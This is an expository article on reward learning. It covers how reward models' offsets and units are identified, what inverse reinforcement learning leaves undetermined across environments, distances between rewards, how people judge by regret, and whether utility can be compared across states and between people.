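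Centring replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses. The responses it removed had average ratings of 3.15 to 3.31, while their replacements averaged 2.65 to 2.92. It also moved up to 102 of the 454 places away from the third of prompts whose candidates had the best ratings. On other material, where the measure was whether responses obeyed explicit instructions, centring lowered compliance by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On news summaries, quality fell for five of the six models and hardly changed for the sixth, though one of the five declines was compatible with zero.

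The researchers also calculated how much each model could gain by keeping its order within prompts but taking a different number of responses from each. Choosing those numbers with perfect knowledge of the ratings would add 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only another 0.04 to 0.06. A real reward model would gain less than the first figure, because a single annotator rated each response and no model can fully predict one person's ratings. Still, most of the shortfall in this task comes from comparisons between prompts, which standard benchmarks never test.

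However, centred scores measure how much better a response is than what two particular models would write, so centring doesn't isolate a pure offset. The size of the loss changed with the choice of those models. A developer who wanted that comparison, perhaps to find responses that would teach a small model something new, might prefer the centred scores even though their average rating is lower.

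### Why do pair-trained scores carry information across prompts?

Three of the six reward models had learned only from pairs, and the other three had learned from ratings of single responses. The models trained only on pairs lost more from centring (0.15 to 0.33 points, compared with 0.07 to 0.15), so their offsets contained useful information even though their training loss did not constrain those offsets.

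This probably happens because responses to different prompts share features, as the brief and detailed answers did. If raters prefer answers that address the question, the network may learn to add two points for doing so on every prompt. When none of the four answers to a prompt addresses the question, all four then get low scores, even though the loss doesn't require this.

An experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fits this account. They replaced every prompt with one generic instruction and scored the same responses again. With the real prompts, a model's average score for a prompt correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. With the generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. So the useful part of the offset depends on how well the responses suit the prompt, and a general preference for polished writing can't explain it.

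Human ratings also do not support much of the variation in these offsets. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores but essentially none of the variance in human ratings. Most of the models gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings showed no clear difference. A developer who filtered such a pool of responses by score would discard good answers to long prompts.

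None of this conflicts with the proof, under which two networks with the same loss can have very different offsets. In the second training experiment, the sets kept using the five Bradley–Terry models had average ratings from 2.97 to 3.11, a range more than twice as wide as with correct means. The models' accuracy within prompts also varied, so unstable offsets may explain only part of this wider range.

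Training on ratings of single responses pushes a reward model to get the offsets right, because a regression loss penalises errors in a prompt's average. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model without pairs. They used a language model to sort users' replies in 186,000 real conversations into four levels of satisfaction, and trained the reward model to predict the level. They report that its scores are consistent across conversations. In the Poolwise test, the model selected a set with an average rating of 3.24 and lost 0.17 points from centring, well within the range of the other models. Absolute labels gave it no visible advantage there, though it had learned from users' satisfaction and the test used annotators' ratings.

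It is also unclear how much a model gains from better-selected training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one language model on preference data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered by centred scores, and found no difference between them. But neither model clearly improved on its starting point, and the judges often changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed, so the test was unlikely to detect a benefit.

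A fixed cut-off score depends even more on the scale than a fixed fraction does, because the score has to mean the same thing on the next pool. For five of the six reward models, a cut-off that kept 30% of one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better responses, because the two data sets drew on different language models, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

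## Does a reward learned in one environment keep its meaning in another?

Scoring a single answer is a one-step problem, but the delivery robot from the earlier example makes a series of choices, each affecting which choices come next. A reward learned from how people steer the robot can fit every decision they made and still send it the wrong way in the second warehouse.

A *state* is now the robot's current situation, such as its position, which its actions can change. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, and every transition earns a reward. The *return* of a path is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. The *value* of a state is the highest expected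 return available from it.

### What behaviour and comparisons leave open

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions would still fit unlimited data of various kinds.

If people always take the best action, their behaviour doesn't determine the reward's unit or the size of most differences in reward between actions. A person who never takes a detour might consider it one point worse than the direct route, or a thousand points worse.

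Noisily optimal people sometimes choose worse actions, but the worse an action is, the less often they choose it. In the usual model, the log-odds of one action over another equal β times the gap between their expected returns, so the assumed noise level sets the unit of reward, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who assumes the wrong β multiplies the whole reward by a constant. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that this is the only mistake in the model of behaviour guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies. β must be wrong by the same factor in every state, so the guarantee doesn't cover people who choose less consistently in unfamiliar parts of the warehouse.

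Developers can also show people two paths and ask which is better. The table lists what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward when β is known and people judge a path by its return.

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Optimal actions | The unit, and how much worse the other actions are |
| Noisily optimal actions | Potential shaping (explained below), and how reward divides among possible next states |
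| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards for transitions the robot can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of paths | Rewards for impossible transitions only |
| Preferences over lotteries of whole paths | The unit, and everything that noisy comparisons of whole paths leave open |

The result that makes comparing parts of paths look like the best option by far assumes that people compare parts of different lengths, including a single step with no step at all. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies the more usual case, in which both parts have the same length. Adding a constant to the reward of every step then changes no comparison, but it can change what a robot does if the robot controls how many steps it takes. A robot that loses a point per step hurries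 to its destination, while one that gains a point per step gets more reward by never arriving.

### Potential shaping and a new discount factor

To shape a reward, give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward of every transition. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the return changes by

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

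The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). Every path from s₀ loses the same amount, so the gaps between their returns stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Shaping doesn't change noisy behaviour either, because the log-odds of choosing one path over another depend only on those gaps. An observer can therefore learn from people's behaviour how much better one path is than another without learning the reward of any single step.

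The cancellation works only if the discount factor stays the same. Suppose the developer learns the reward from people who discount by γ₁, then builds a robot that plans further ahead and discounts by γ₂. The shaping terms now change the return by

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) × (Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …)

The second part differs between routes and can be any size, because behaviour does not limit Φ. This example is adapted from a three-state one in Skalse and Abate. A robot can go straight to the loading dock for 5 points, or enter a corridor for 0 points and reach the dock on the next step for 6. If the corridor has a potential of 20 and the other states have 0, with γ₁ = 0.9, entering the corridor gains 0.9 × 20 = 18 points and leaving it loses 20.

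| | Direct route | Corridor, true reward | Corridor, shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| Second step | – | 6 | −14 |
| Return when γ = 0.9 | 5 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Return when γ = 0.99 | 5 | 5.94 | 4.14 |

Under the true reward, the corridor is the better route at both discount factors. The shaped reward fits all behaviour at 0.9 but leads to the wrong route at 0.99. With a potential of 2,000, the corridor would lose 180 points.

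Nothing in particular pushes a learning algorithm toward a potential of 20, let alone 2,000. With a slight penalty on squared rewards, it would learn about −0.14 for the direct route and 0.14 and 0.13 for the corridor's two steps. In this example the penalty keeps the routes in the right order at 0.99, but the learned reward puts the corridor ahead by 0.41 points when the true gap is 0.94.

If every potential is between −1 and 1, the part of the error that differs between routes is at most |γ₁ − γ₂| / (1 − γ₂). This is about 0.11 points when the discount factor changes from 0.9 to 0.91, but 9 points when it changes from 0.9 to 0.99. A developer who relies on a limit on the potentials is assuming something about the true reward that the observed behaviour did not show.

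### When the same action leads somewhere else

Changes in transition probabilities cause a different problem. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery floor on which a robot that tries to go right lands straight to its right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 point for each of these squares, while another might take away 1 point for the square straight to the right and give 2 points for each diagonal. Both average 1 point for trying to go right. If the rewards for going left are the same with the signs reversed, both average −1 there, and the robot's behavior on this floor can't distinguish the two functions. On a dry floor the robot always moves straight, so it goes right under the first function and left under the second.

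Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger version. For any expected rewards assigned to the actions whose results differ between the two floors, some reward function fits all the behaviour on the old floor and gives exactly those expected rewards on the new one.

This result requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the developer can no longer shift reward between possible next states. Shaping is still possible, but it has to use the average potential of the next state under the original transition probabilities, and that average no longer cancels when the probabilities change. Restricting the reward to the state and action therefore reduces the ambiguity but doesn't guarantee that the reward will transfer.

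The transfer theorems in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cover both kinds of change. They assume a finite number of states and actions, unlimited data, and a correct model of how people act:

- For new transition probabilities, the theorems require that behaviour cannot reveal how reward divides among next states, and that the probabilities differ for at least one state and action.
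- For a new discount factor, they require that behaviour cannot reveal potential shaping, and that in at least one state the choice of action affects what happens next.

Optimal behaviour and the two standard models of noisily optimal behaviour all meet these conditions. In each case, some reward that fits the data has the wrong optimal policies in the new environment. Skalse and Abate also show that, for any observed behaviour, two rewards that fit it can be as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. Even a tiny change in the environment is enough, because the undetected part of the reward can outweigh the rest.

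These results describe the worst case among all rewards that fit the behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that a developer might do better if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards, which seems a reasonable hope for a warehouse. But the theorems show that behaviour alone can't provide a guarantee. The same problem can arise in the original environment if the developer is wrong about how heavily people discount the future.

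### Distances that ignore the unit

Researchers often want to check a learned reward against a known one, but comparing the raw numbers is useless when shaping and the unit are arbitrary. The EPIC distance, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, averages each reward over chosen states and actions in a way that cancels shaping, then measures the correlation between the two results. Positive multipliers and added constants don't change the correlation, so the unit doesn't affect the distance. The distance does depend on the discount factor and on which transitions the researcher chose to average over.

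STARC distances, which Skalse and Abate use, bring in the environment's transition probabilities. The standard version has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with its average over the possible next states, and use shaping to make the rewards as small as possible (measured by the sum of their squares).
2. Divide all the rewards by the square root of that sum, which removes the unit.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

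In a one-step choice between a poor, a fair and a good answer, the first step just subtracts the mean. The cookery rewards of 0, 1 and 3 from the earlier example are at a distance of 0.09 from the tax rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying the tax rewards by 8, to get 0, 8 and 16, gives a distance of 0 from the original tax rewards, while reversing their order, to get 2, 1 and 0, gives a distance of 1.

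A small STARC distance limits how much true return the developer can lose by switching to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high as the old one. The loss is at most a constant times the distance times the difference in true return between the best and worst policies. Skalse and Abate also prove a matching lower bound, so when the distance is large, some such switch loses a large fraction of that difference.

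The guarantee holds only for the transition probabilities and discount factor used in the calculation. The shaped corridor reward is at distance 0 from the true one when γ is 0.9, but not when γ is 0.99. Dividing out the unit can also hide a difference in scale that a developer cares about. In the earlier example, the learned reward was 2 times the true reward on emails and 0.25 times on contracts. The distance is 0 if the developer tests each kind of request separately, but about 0.32 if one environment contains both kinds equally often.

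### Do people judge by summed reward or by regret?

Comparing parts of paths avoids most of this ambiguity only if people score each part by the sum of the rewards within it, which Knox and colleagues doubt. In one of their examples, a robot loses a point per step until it reaches a goal. It takes two steps towards the goal in one clip and two steps away in another. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. Most people would surely prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer.

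Their alternative is *regret*, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best decisions. When actions have certain results and there is no discounting, it equals

value of the first state − (summed reward + value of the last state)

If the robot starts five steps from the goal, the first state has value −5. Moving two steps closer gives a reward of −2 and ends in a state of value −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Moving two steps away gives the same reward but ends in a state of value −7, so the regret is 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people prefer the clip in which the robot moves closer 98% of the time.

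Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that the regret model predicted them better than the summed-reward model. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to policies that matched people's interests better. Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited preferences based on regret identify a reward with the right optimal policies, while preferences based on summed reward may not. The grid-world task had no randomness, so their data can't show how people judge a bad decision with a lucky outcome, such as buying a winning lottery ticket.

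Most developers still assume that people choose by summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what these developers learn if people actually judge by regret. The learned number for each action is then the negative of its regret, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. This equals the true reward after shaping, with each state's value as its potential. Treating this number as the reward preserves the optimal policies if it is learned without error, but errors can give a loop a positive total reward, and the agent may then repeat it forever. Subtracting the highest learned number in each state from every action's number in that state fixed this in 90 small grid worlds.

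The shaping here comes from people's own judgements rather than a contrived worst case, and it causes problems when the environment changes. The learned reward reflects which actions were best in the old warehouse. Suppose a shelf then falls across the corridor. Going forward from that spot used to be the best action, so its learned reward is 0, while backing out has a negative reward. A robot that maximises the learned reward will push against the shelf indefinitely, losing one point of true reward per step.

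How people judge also depends on how developers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed one group the summed reward or regret of each path, trained a second group to judge by one of these measures, and reworded the question for a third. Displaying the numbers and training both brought people's choices close to the intended preference model, while rewording helped only in some settings. When trained people moved to a new task, they failed to follow one of the models. Training is more practical than displaying the numbers, which requires already knowing the reward, but this failure suggests that it may not transfer. Which model people follow matters less when they rate single chatbot replies, where the models mostly agree, and would matter more if they rated long conversations or multi-step tasks.

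### Rewarding the means

People may also judge a clip by where it ends without subtracting the value of where it began. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. In the second case, an assistant that learns "vegetables are good" will serve her well until someone invents a healthy ice cream.

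They prove that this confusion can be complete, with the learned reward of each state equal to its value plus a constant. This happens if people compare single transitions from the same state by adding the reward so far to the value of the state reached, the developer assumes that people add up only rewards, and the comparisons link all the states.

Treating value as reward can go badly wrong even in the environment where people made the choices. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent in a common state (reward 0) has a small probability ε per step of moving to an intermediate state (reward −1). From there it can either stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M, and then return to the common state. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. The value of the intermediate state is about 97 points above that of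 the common state, because the goal is one step away. An agent that treats value as reward will therefore stay in the intermediate state forever, earning a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

With these numbers, an agent makes the same mistake even if its reward is 97% true reward and only 3% value, and the threshold is just over 2% value. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing causes this mistake when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

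Regret-based judgements do less harm in the original environment because they reward changes in value, so an agent earns nothing extra by staying in a promising state. When the learned reward is the value itself, the agent collects it again at every step it stays there. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever agents can rarely revisit the most rewarding states but can easily stay in promising ones. Their theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state example, and they concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

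### Learning from several environments

The most direct remedy is to watch people pursue the same goal in more than one environment. In the two-route example, call the direct reward d and the two corridor rewards a and b. Noisily optimal people with β equal to 1 reveal a return gap of 0.4 between the routes when γ is 0.9, and 0.94 when it is 0.99:

a + 0.9b − d = 0.4
a + 0.99b − d = 0.94

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.09b = 0.54, so b is 6 and a is 5 less than d. These are the true values, and they rule out the potential of 20.

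*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that when experts maximise the same reward in environments whose transition probabilities differ enough, their behaviour can identify the reward up to an added constant. A developer can then compute optimal policies for any other environment with the same reward. It is often easy to create enough variation, for example by changing the friction of a floor or the mass of an object.

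"Enough" has an exact meaning for two experts when the reward depends on the state and action. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that would leave both experts' behaviour the same. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the developer needs more variety, because they can learn only one average over the landing squares from each floor. Three landing squares therefore require at least three different floors.

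Meeting the condition exactly may not help much in practice. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example that meets it. Both experts are close to optimal under the learned reward, but that reward performs very poorly in a new environment. The corridor equations show how this can happen. An error of 0.1 in one of the gaps changes b by about 1.1 points. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.91, the same error would change b by 10 points.

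The method also requires people to be equally consistent in both environments. If β were 0.5 in the second one, the developer would observe a gap of 0.47 instead of 0.94 and conclude that b is 0.78, not 6. Observing people in an unfamiliar environment provides the variety required for identification, but their choices are also most likely to become noisier there.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that even data from multiple experts can fail to identify a reward when the state includes exogenous variables, which actions do not influence. If rain follows the same pattern at every outdoor depot, a bonus of 10 points for each step in the rain doesn't affect anyone's choice of route, so observing more depots won't reveal it. The bonus can do harm only when a robot can choose between working in the rain and waiting for it to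 stop.

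## Can units of utility be compared across states or between people?

The rain bonus at the outdoor depots was an offset, but rain could also change the unit. Compared with dry days, differences between outcomes on rainy days might matter twice as much as the learned reward implies, and people's choices could still look the same. Similarly, one person may care twice as much as another about everything and still make the same choices.

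Both problems have the same form. Suppose a decision has different outcomes in different states (here again features of the world outside the chooser's control, such as the weather) or for different people. Its total value is

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

Each term in the sum w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … can represent a state or a person. For a state, w is the probability that the chooser gives to it, and u is the utility of the outcome in that state. For a person, w is the weight that a decision-maker gives to them, and u is their utility. Doubling u₁ and halving w₁ leaves the total unchanged. Choices therefore don't fix the scale of utility for each state or person, because each u can be multiplied by its own positive number if its w is divided by the same number.

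### Probability and utility appear only as a product

In an invented example, workers at a depot decide each morning whether to send out a robot, before they know the weather. Sending it out loses 5 points if it rains and gains 1 point if the weather stays dry. Keeping it indoors is worth 0. The table gives two explanations of the workers' choices.

| | True utilities | Rescaled utilities |
|---|---|---|
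| Workers' probabilities of rain and dry weather | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Utility of going out in rain and in dry weather | −5 and 1 | −3.125 and 2.5 |
| Expected utility of going out at this depot | −2 | −2 |
| Expected utility where the chance of rain is 0.2 | −0.2 | +1.375 |

The second explanation multiplies the utilities by 0.625 in the rain and by 2.5 in dry weather. Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, both explanations predict the same choice here and in every other bet on the weather. The difference is harmless as long as the robot stays at this depot.

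The difference between the two explanations matters when the developer moves the robot to a depot where rain is known to fall on 20% of days. The robot should then stay indoors under the first explanation and go out under the second.

A developer can work out the utilities from how often it rained at the old depot only if the workers' beliefs matched the rainfall records. If it rained on half the days but the workers expected rain on 80% of them, perhaps after a bad winter, the second explanation is correct.

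*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives the general proof. If beliefs p and utilities u explain someone's choices, and q is any other set of beliefs that gives every state a nonzero probability, then multiplying the utilities in each state by p/q gives another explanation that fits every choice equally well. An analyst could therefore attribute almost any beliefs to the chooser, including the belief that all states are equally likely.

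Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives a unique probability for each event, along with utilities on an interval scale, from choices among bets with no stated probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state, and Savage's axioms do not imply that. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) quotes a letter in which Savage called the problem serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

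Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and can enjoy it with her. If a dollar is then worth three times as much to her, her indifference implies that she thinks he has only a 75% chance.

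Some changes in utility do show up in choices. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015), Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that he thinks is equally likely to cure her or kill her. If she lives, an amount of money x has utility x to him. If she dies, he becomes more cautious, and x has utility √x. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and happens only if she survives than bet on her death, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. For a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death, because 0.5 × √9 is more than 0.1 × 9. This reversal violates one of Savage's axioms, so an observer could detect the change in utility. If her death instead halved the utility of every amount, his choices would satisfy all the axioms, and the observer would conclude that he thought survival twice as likely as death.

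### What counts as the same outcome?

An analyst could assume that the same outcome has the same utility in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane pointed out in 1990 that the resulting probabilities depend on which outcomes the analyst treats as constant. Their example, as Baccelli retells it, involves two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state. Suppose a dollar buys one euro in state 1 but only half a euro in state 2.

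Someone who values money in proportion to its amount is indifferent between winning a dollar in state 1 and winning a dollar in state 2. If we assume a dollar has the same value in both states, this preference implies that the person thinks the states are equally likely. But a euro buys two dollars in state 2 and only one in state 1, so the person finds a euro in state 2 twice as attractive as one in state 1. If we instead assume a euro has the same value in both states, the person's preferences imply that they give state 2 a probability of two-thirds.

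The developer at the depot has a similar choice. If deliveries take longer in the rain, a delivered parcel and an hour of the robot's time can't both keep the same value in all weather. Which value the developer holds constant will affect the beliefs inferred from the workers' choices, and therefore the utilities the robot uses at the next depot.

### Separating beliefs from utilities

Edi Karni and others proposed asking for hypothetical preferences. The developer could ask the workers whether they would send the robot out if the chance of rain were some stated number. They should be indifferent at 1/6 under the first explanation and at 4/9 under the second, so a single answer can tell the two apart. But the workers can't set the chance of rain, so they never have to act on their answers. Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution needs preferences of this kind, which go beyond choices.

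Another approach is to look for choices in which the probabilities really do change. Drèze gives the example of a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores. He may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks his mast. Two things can change these probabilities:

- Tomorrow's weather forecast will tell him more about whether there will be a storm. Suppose the weather office puts even odds on a calm forecast, which would mean no storm, and a stormy one. If the sailor is indifferent between getting one bonus after a calm forecast and another after a stormy one, the two bonuses add the same expected utility. This links the unit in calm weather to the unit in a storm.
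- Taking a crew makes a broken mast less likely if there is a storm. How the sailor's preferences over bets depend on having a crew links the units in the two kinds of storm.

The forecast works because its probabilities come from the weather office, not from the sailor's own beliefs. In general, the available actions and information must produce at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states, and the actions must not change how the sailor values the outcomes. Drèze thinks his full condition is unlikely to hold in many situations, perhaps most. The condition resembles the requirement for learning a reward from experts in several environments, which must also differ in enough ways.

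Tsakas's method adds an event that the person has no stake in once the state is known. In his example, a woman's paralysed husband joins a drug trial and has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. She cares whether he recovers, but once she knows whether he has, she doesn't care which treatment he got. Researchers can therefore offer her bets on the treatment that pay out only if he recovers. Both sides of each bet pay out in the same state, so the unit of utility in that state cancels out.

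Suppose the bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at 60% if he recovered and at one-third if he did not. Write μ for her probability of recovery on the placebo and ν for her probability on the drug. Then

ν / (μ + ν) = 0.6 and (1 − ν) / (2 − μ − ν) = 1/3

These equations give μ = 0.5 and ν = 0.75. The method fails if she thinks the drug makes no difference, because the treatment then carries no information about recovery. The method still relies on an assumption about her utility, but "she doesn't care which pill he took" is much easier to believe than "she values money equally whether or not he recovers".

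The remaining approach depends on people not maximising expected utility. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen describes someone so unsure of the chance of injury that they judge a health insurance contract by its worse outcome. They buy cover until being injured with the payout is as good as being healthy without it, so the purchase shows which outcomes in the two states have equal utility. Mononen proves that choices identify both beliefs and utilities for a wide range of such people, provided they are uncertain enough about the probabilities of all the states, and describes the failure to identify them under expected utility as a knife-edge case.

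Baccelli reached a similar result in 2019 but thought it only a partial solution. He had to assume that an outcome's utility in a given state does not depend on which option the person chose. The beliefs recovered this way may also mix what people think is likely with how much they dislike uncertainty. Whether choices reveal someone's beliefs then depends on what those beliefs are, which he calls an admission of failure. His caution seems justified for reward learning, where the standard models assume that people add up rewards weighted by probability. Under that assumption, bets with fixed probabilities can't reveal the multiplier.

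### The same problem between people

Mononen also points out that the states in these models can stand for members of a society, and the probabilities for the weights a planner gives them. The depot table would then describe a policy under which one person loses 5 points and another gains 1. A planner who rejects this policy may weigh the two people equally, or may favour the first person and think that she loses less than 5 points and the second person gains more than 1.

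The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could settle whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. People's choices show how they rank their options, but nobody can look into two minds and compare how satisfied they are. Robbins accepted that people make these comparisons every day and that policy often relies on them. But he thought that treating everyone as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical assumption, which economists should not present as a scientific finding.

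John Harsanyi replied in the 1950s that people can compare utilities by imagining themselves with someone else's tastes and circumstances. An impartial observer would choose between policies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. He also proved that if the members of a society and its planner all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the planner is indifferent whenever every member is, then the planner must rank policies by a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

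The common unit has to come from the imagined lottery, because the theorem leaves each person's multiplier free. The lottery relies on hypothetical preferences over pairs of a person and an outcome, much as Karni's method uses pairs of a state and an outcome. Harsanyi believed that observers who knew enough psychology would agree in their comparisons. If two observers disagree, though, neither can test their answer by becoming someone else, so Robbins's objection still applies to the evidence even if the comparison has a correct answer.

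### Giving everyone an equal say

Someone who distrusts imagined comparisons can try to take a unit from each person's own preferences. *Range normalisation*, also called the zero–one rule, gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. The economist Amartya Sen objected that other rules look just as fair, such as giving the worst option 0 and scaling utilities so that they add up to 1 across all options.

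Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) compare several such rules in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* and argue for *variance normalisation*, which divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options. They write mainly about people unsure which moral theory is right, but the same mathematics applies to comparing utilities between people. GRPO applies variance normalisation to each prompt's rewards.

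They judge each rule by whether it gives everyone an equal say. In an invented example, Cara rates five of ten options 1 and the other five 0. Dan rates one option 1, one option 0 and the other eight 0.5. Range normalisation leaves both sets of ratings unchanged. But if a vote offers two of the options at random, the average gap between them is 0.56 for Cara and 0.20 for Dan, so Cara has much more influence on most votes. After variance normalisation, the average gaps are 1.11 for Cara and 0.89 for Dan.

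In the paper's example, Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that absolutely forbids lying, and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation treats a lie under the first theory as equal in badness to those ten billion lives under the second. She therefore may not lie to a murderer to save her family, even though she is almost sure that she should.

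Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments for variance. One starts from the fact that a person who rates all options equally has no influence on the result. They measure a person's say by the distance from that person's utilities to the nearest set in which all options are equal. If the utilities are u₁ to uₙ and their mean is m, the nearest such set gives every option m, and the straight-line distance is

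√((u₁ − m)² + (u₂ − m)² + … + (uₙ − m)²)

This distance is the standard deviation times √n, so giving everyone the same distance gives everyone the same variance. Other measures of distance give different rules. Using only the largest difference gives range normalisation, and adding up the absolute differences gives a rule based on the average distance from the median. The paper argues for the straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but acknowledges that this choice is not obviously correct.

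The other argument is based on how much a person gains, on average, from a slight increase in their weight when nobody knows what the others want. The chance that the extra weight reverses a choice between two options is proportional to the person's utility gap between them, and the benefit of reversing it is equal to that gap. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance of the person's utilities. Equalising the expected benefit across people thus means equalising their variances. Equalising only the chance of changing the result would equalise the average gap instead.

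This second argument gives a better reason for squaring the gaps, since people do care more about winning some votes than others. But it measures each person's benefit in the normalised units, so it can't show that those units match how much people care. Normalising gives someone who cares mildly about everything the same say as someone who cares intensely.

Fairness may require giving each person an equal say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three things normalisation might do: measure how utilities really compare, set the true comparison aside for the sake of fairness, or provide an agreed scale where no true comparison exists. They do not say which of these it achieves, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on measuring how utilities really compare.

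### A unit that depends on the list of options

Normalised units change when the options change. Suppose Ann values options a, b and c at 1, 0 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 1 and 0. Options a and b tie under both rules. Adding an option d, worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Ben, or a second copy of a, can change the normalised units.

| Options | Rule | Ann's gap in favour of a over b | Ben's gap in favour of b over a |
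|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | Range | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c | Variance | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| a, b, c, d | Range | 0.1 | 1 |
| a, b, c, d | Variance | 0.24 | 2.31 |
| a, copy of a, b, c | Range | 1 | 1 |
| a, copy of a, b, c | Variance | 2.00 | 2.31 |

Adding d makes b beat a under both rules, although neither person has changed their mind about a or b. Ann loses influence over the choice between a and b because she would love d. If d later turns out to be unavailable, a and b tie again only if someone recalculates the units.

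The copy of *a* affects only variance normalisation. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by one of the trio's collaborators, lists this sensitivity to copies among the variance rule's weaknesses. Another is that the result depends on details that everyone considers irrelevant, such as the colour of the ink on a proposal. If Ann can make a separate choice for each colour, some of her plans mix good and bad choices, so a typical plan is closer to the middle. With two equally likely colours, the variance of her utility across plans halves, although her best and worst plans have the same utility as before. If Ben's choices do not depend on the ink, Ann's influence relative to his grows by about 41%.

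The post concludes that range normalisation, which it calls the dumbest method, has the best formal properties. It also reports that the joint work, which used a different test, found no method clearly superior in every way. Range normalisation ignores duplicates but lets a single extreme option set the unit, while variance normalisation uses all the options but depends on how someone counts them. Counting is a serious problem for chatbot answers, since a language model can produce any number of near-copies. The post adds that every rule of this kind lets irrelevant options affect the result, unless it gives one person all the power or sometimes picks an option that is worse for everyone.

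Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would not normalise over only the options at hand. They prove that doing so can produce cycles, with an example that also works for three people with equal weights:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second person | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third person | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, any such rule gives everyone the same gap, so the majority wins. B then beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

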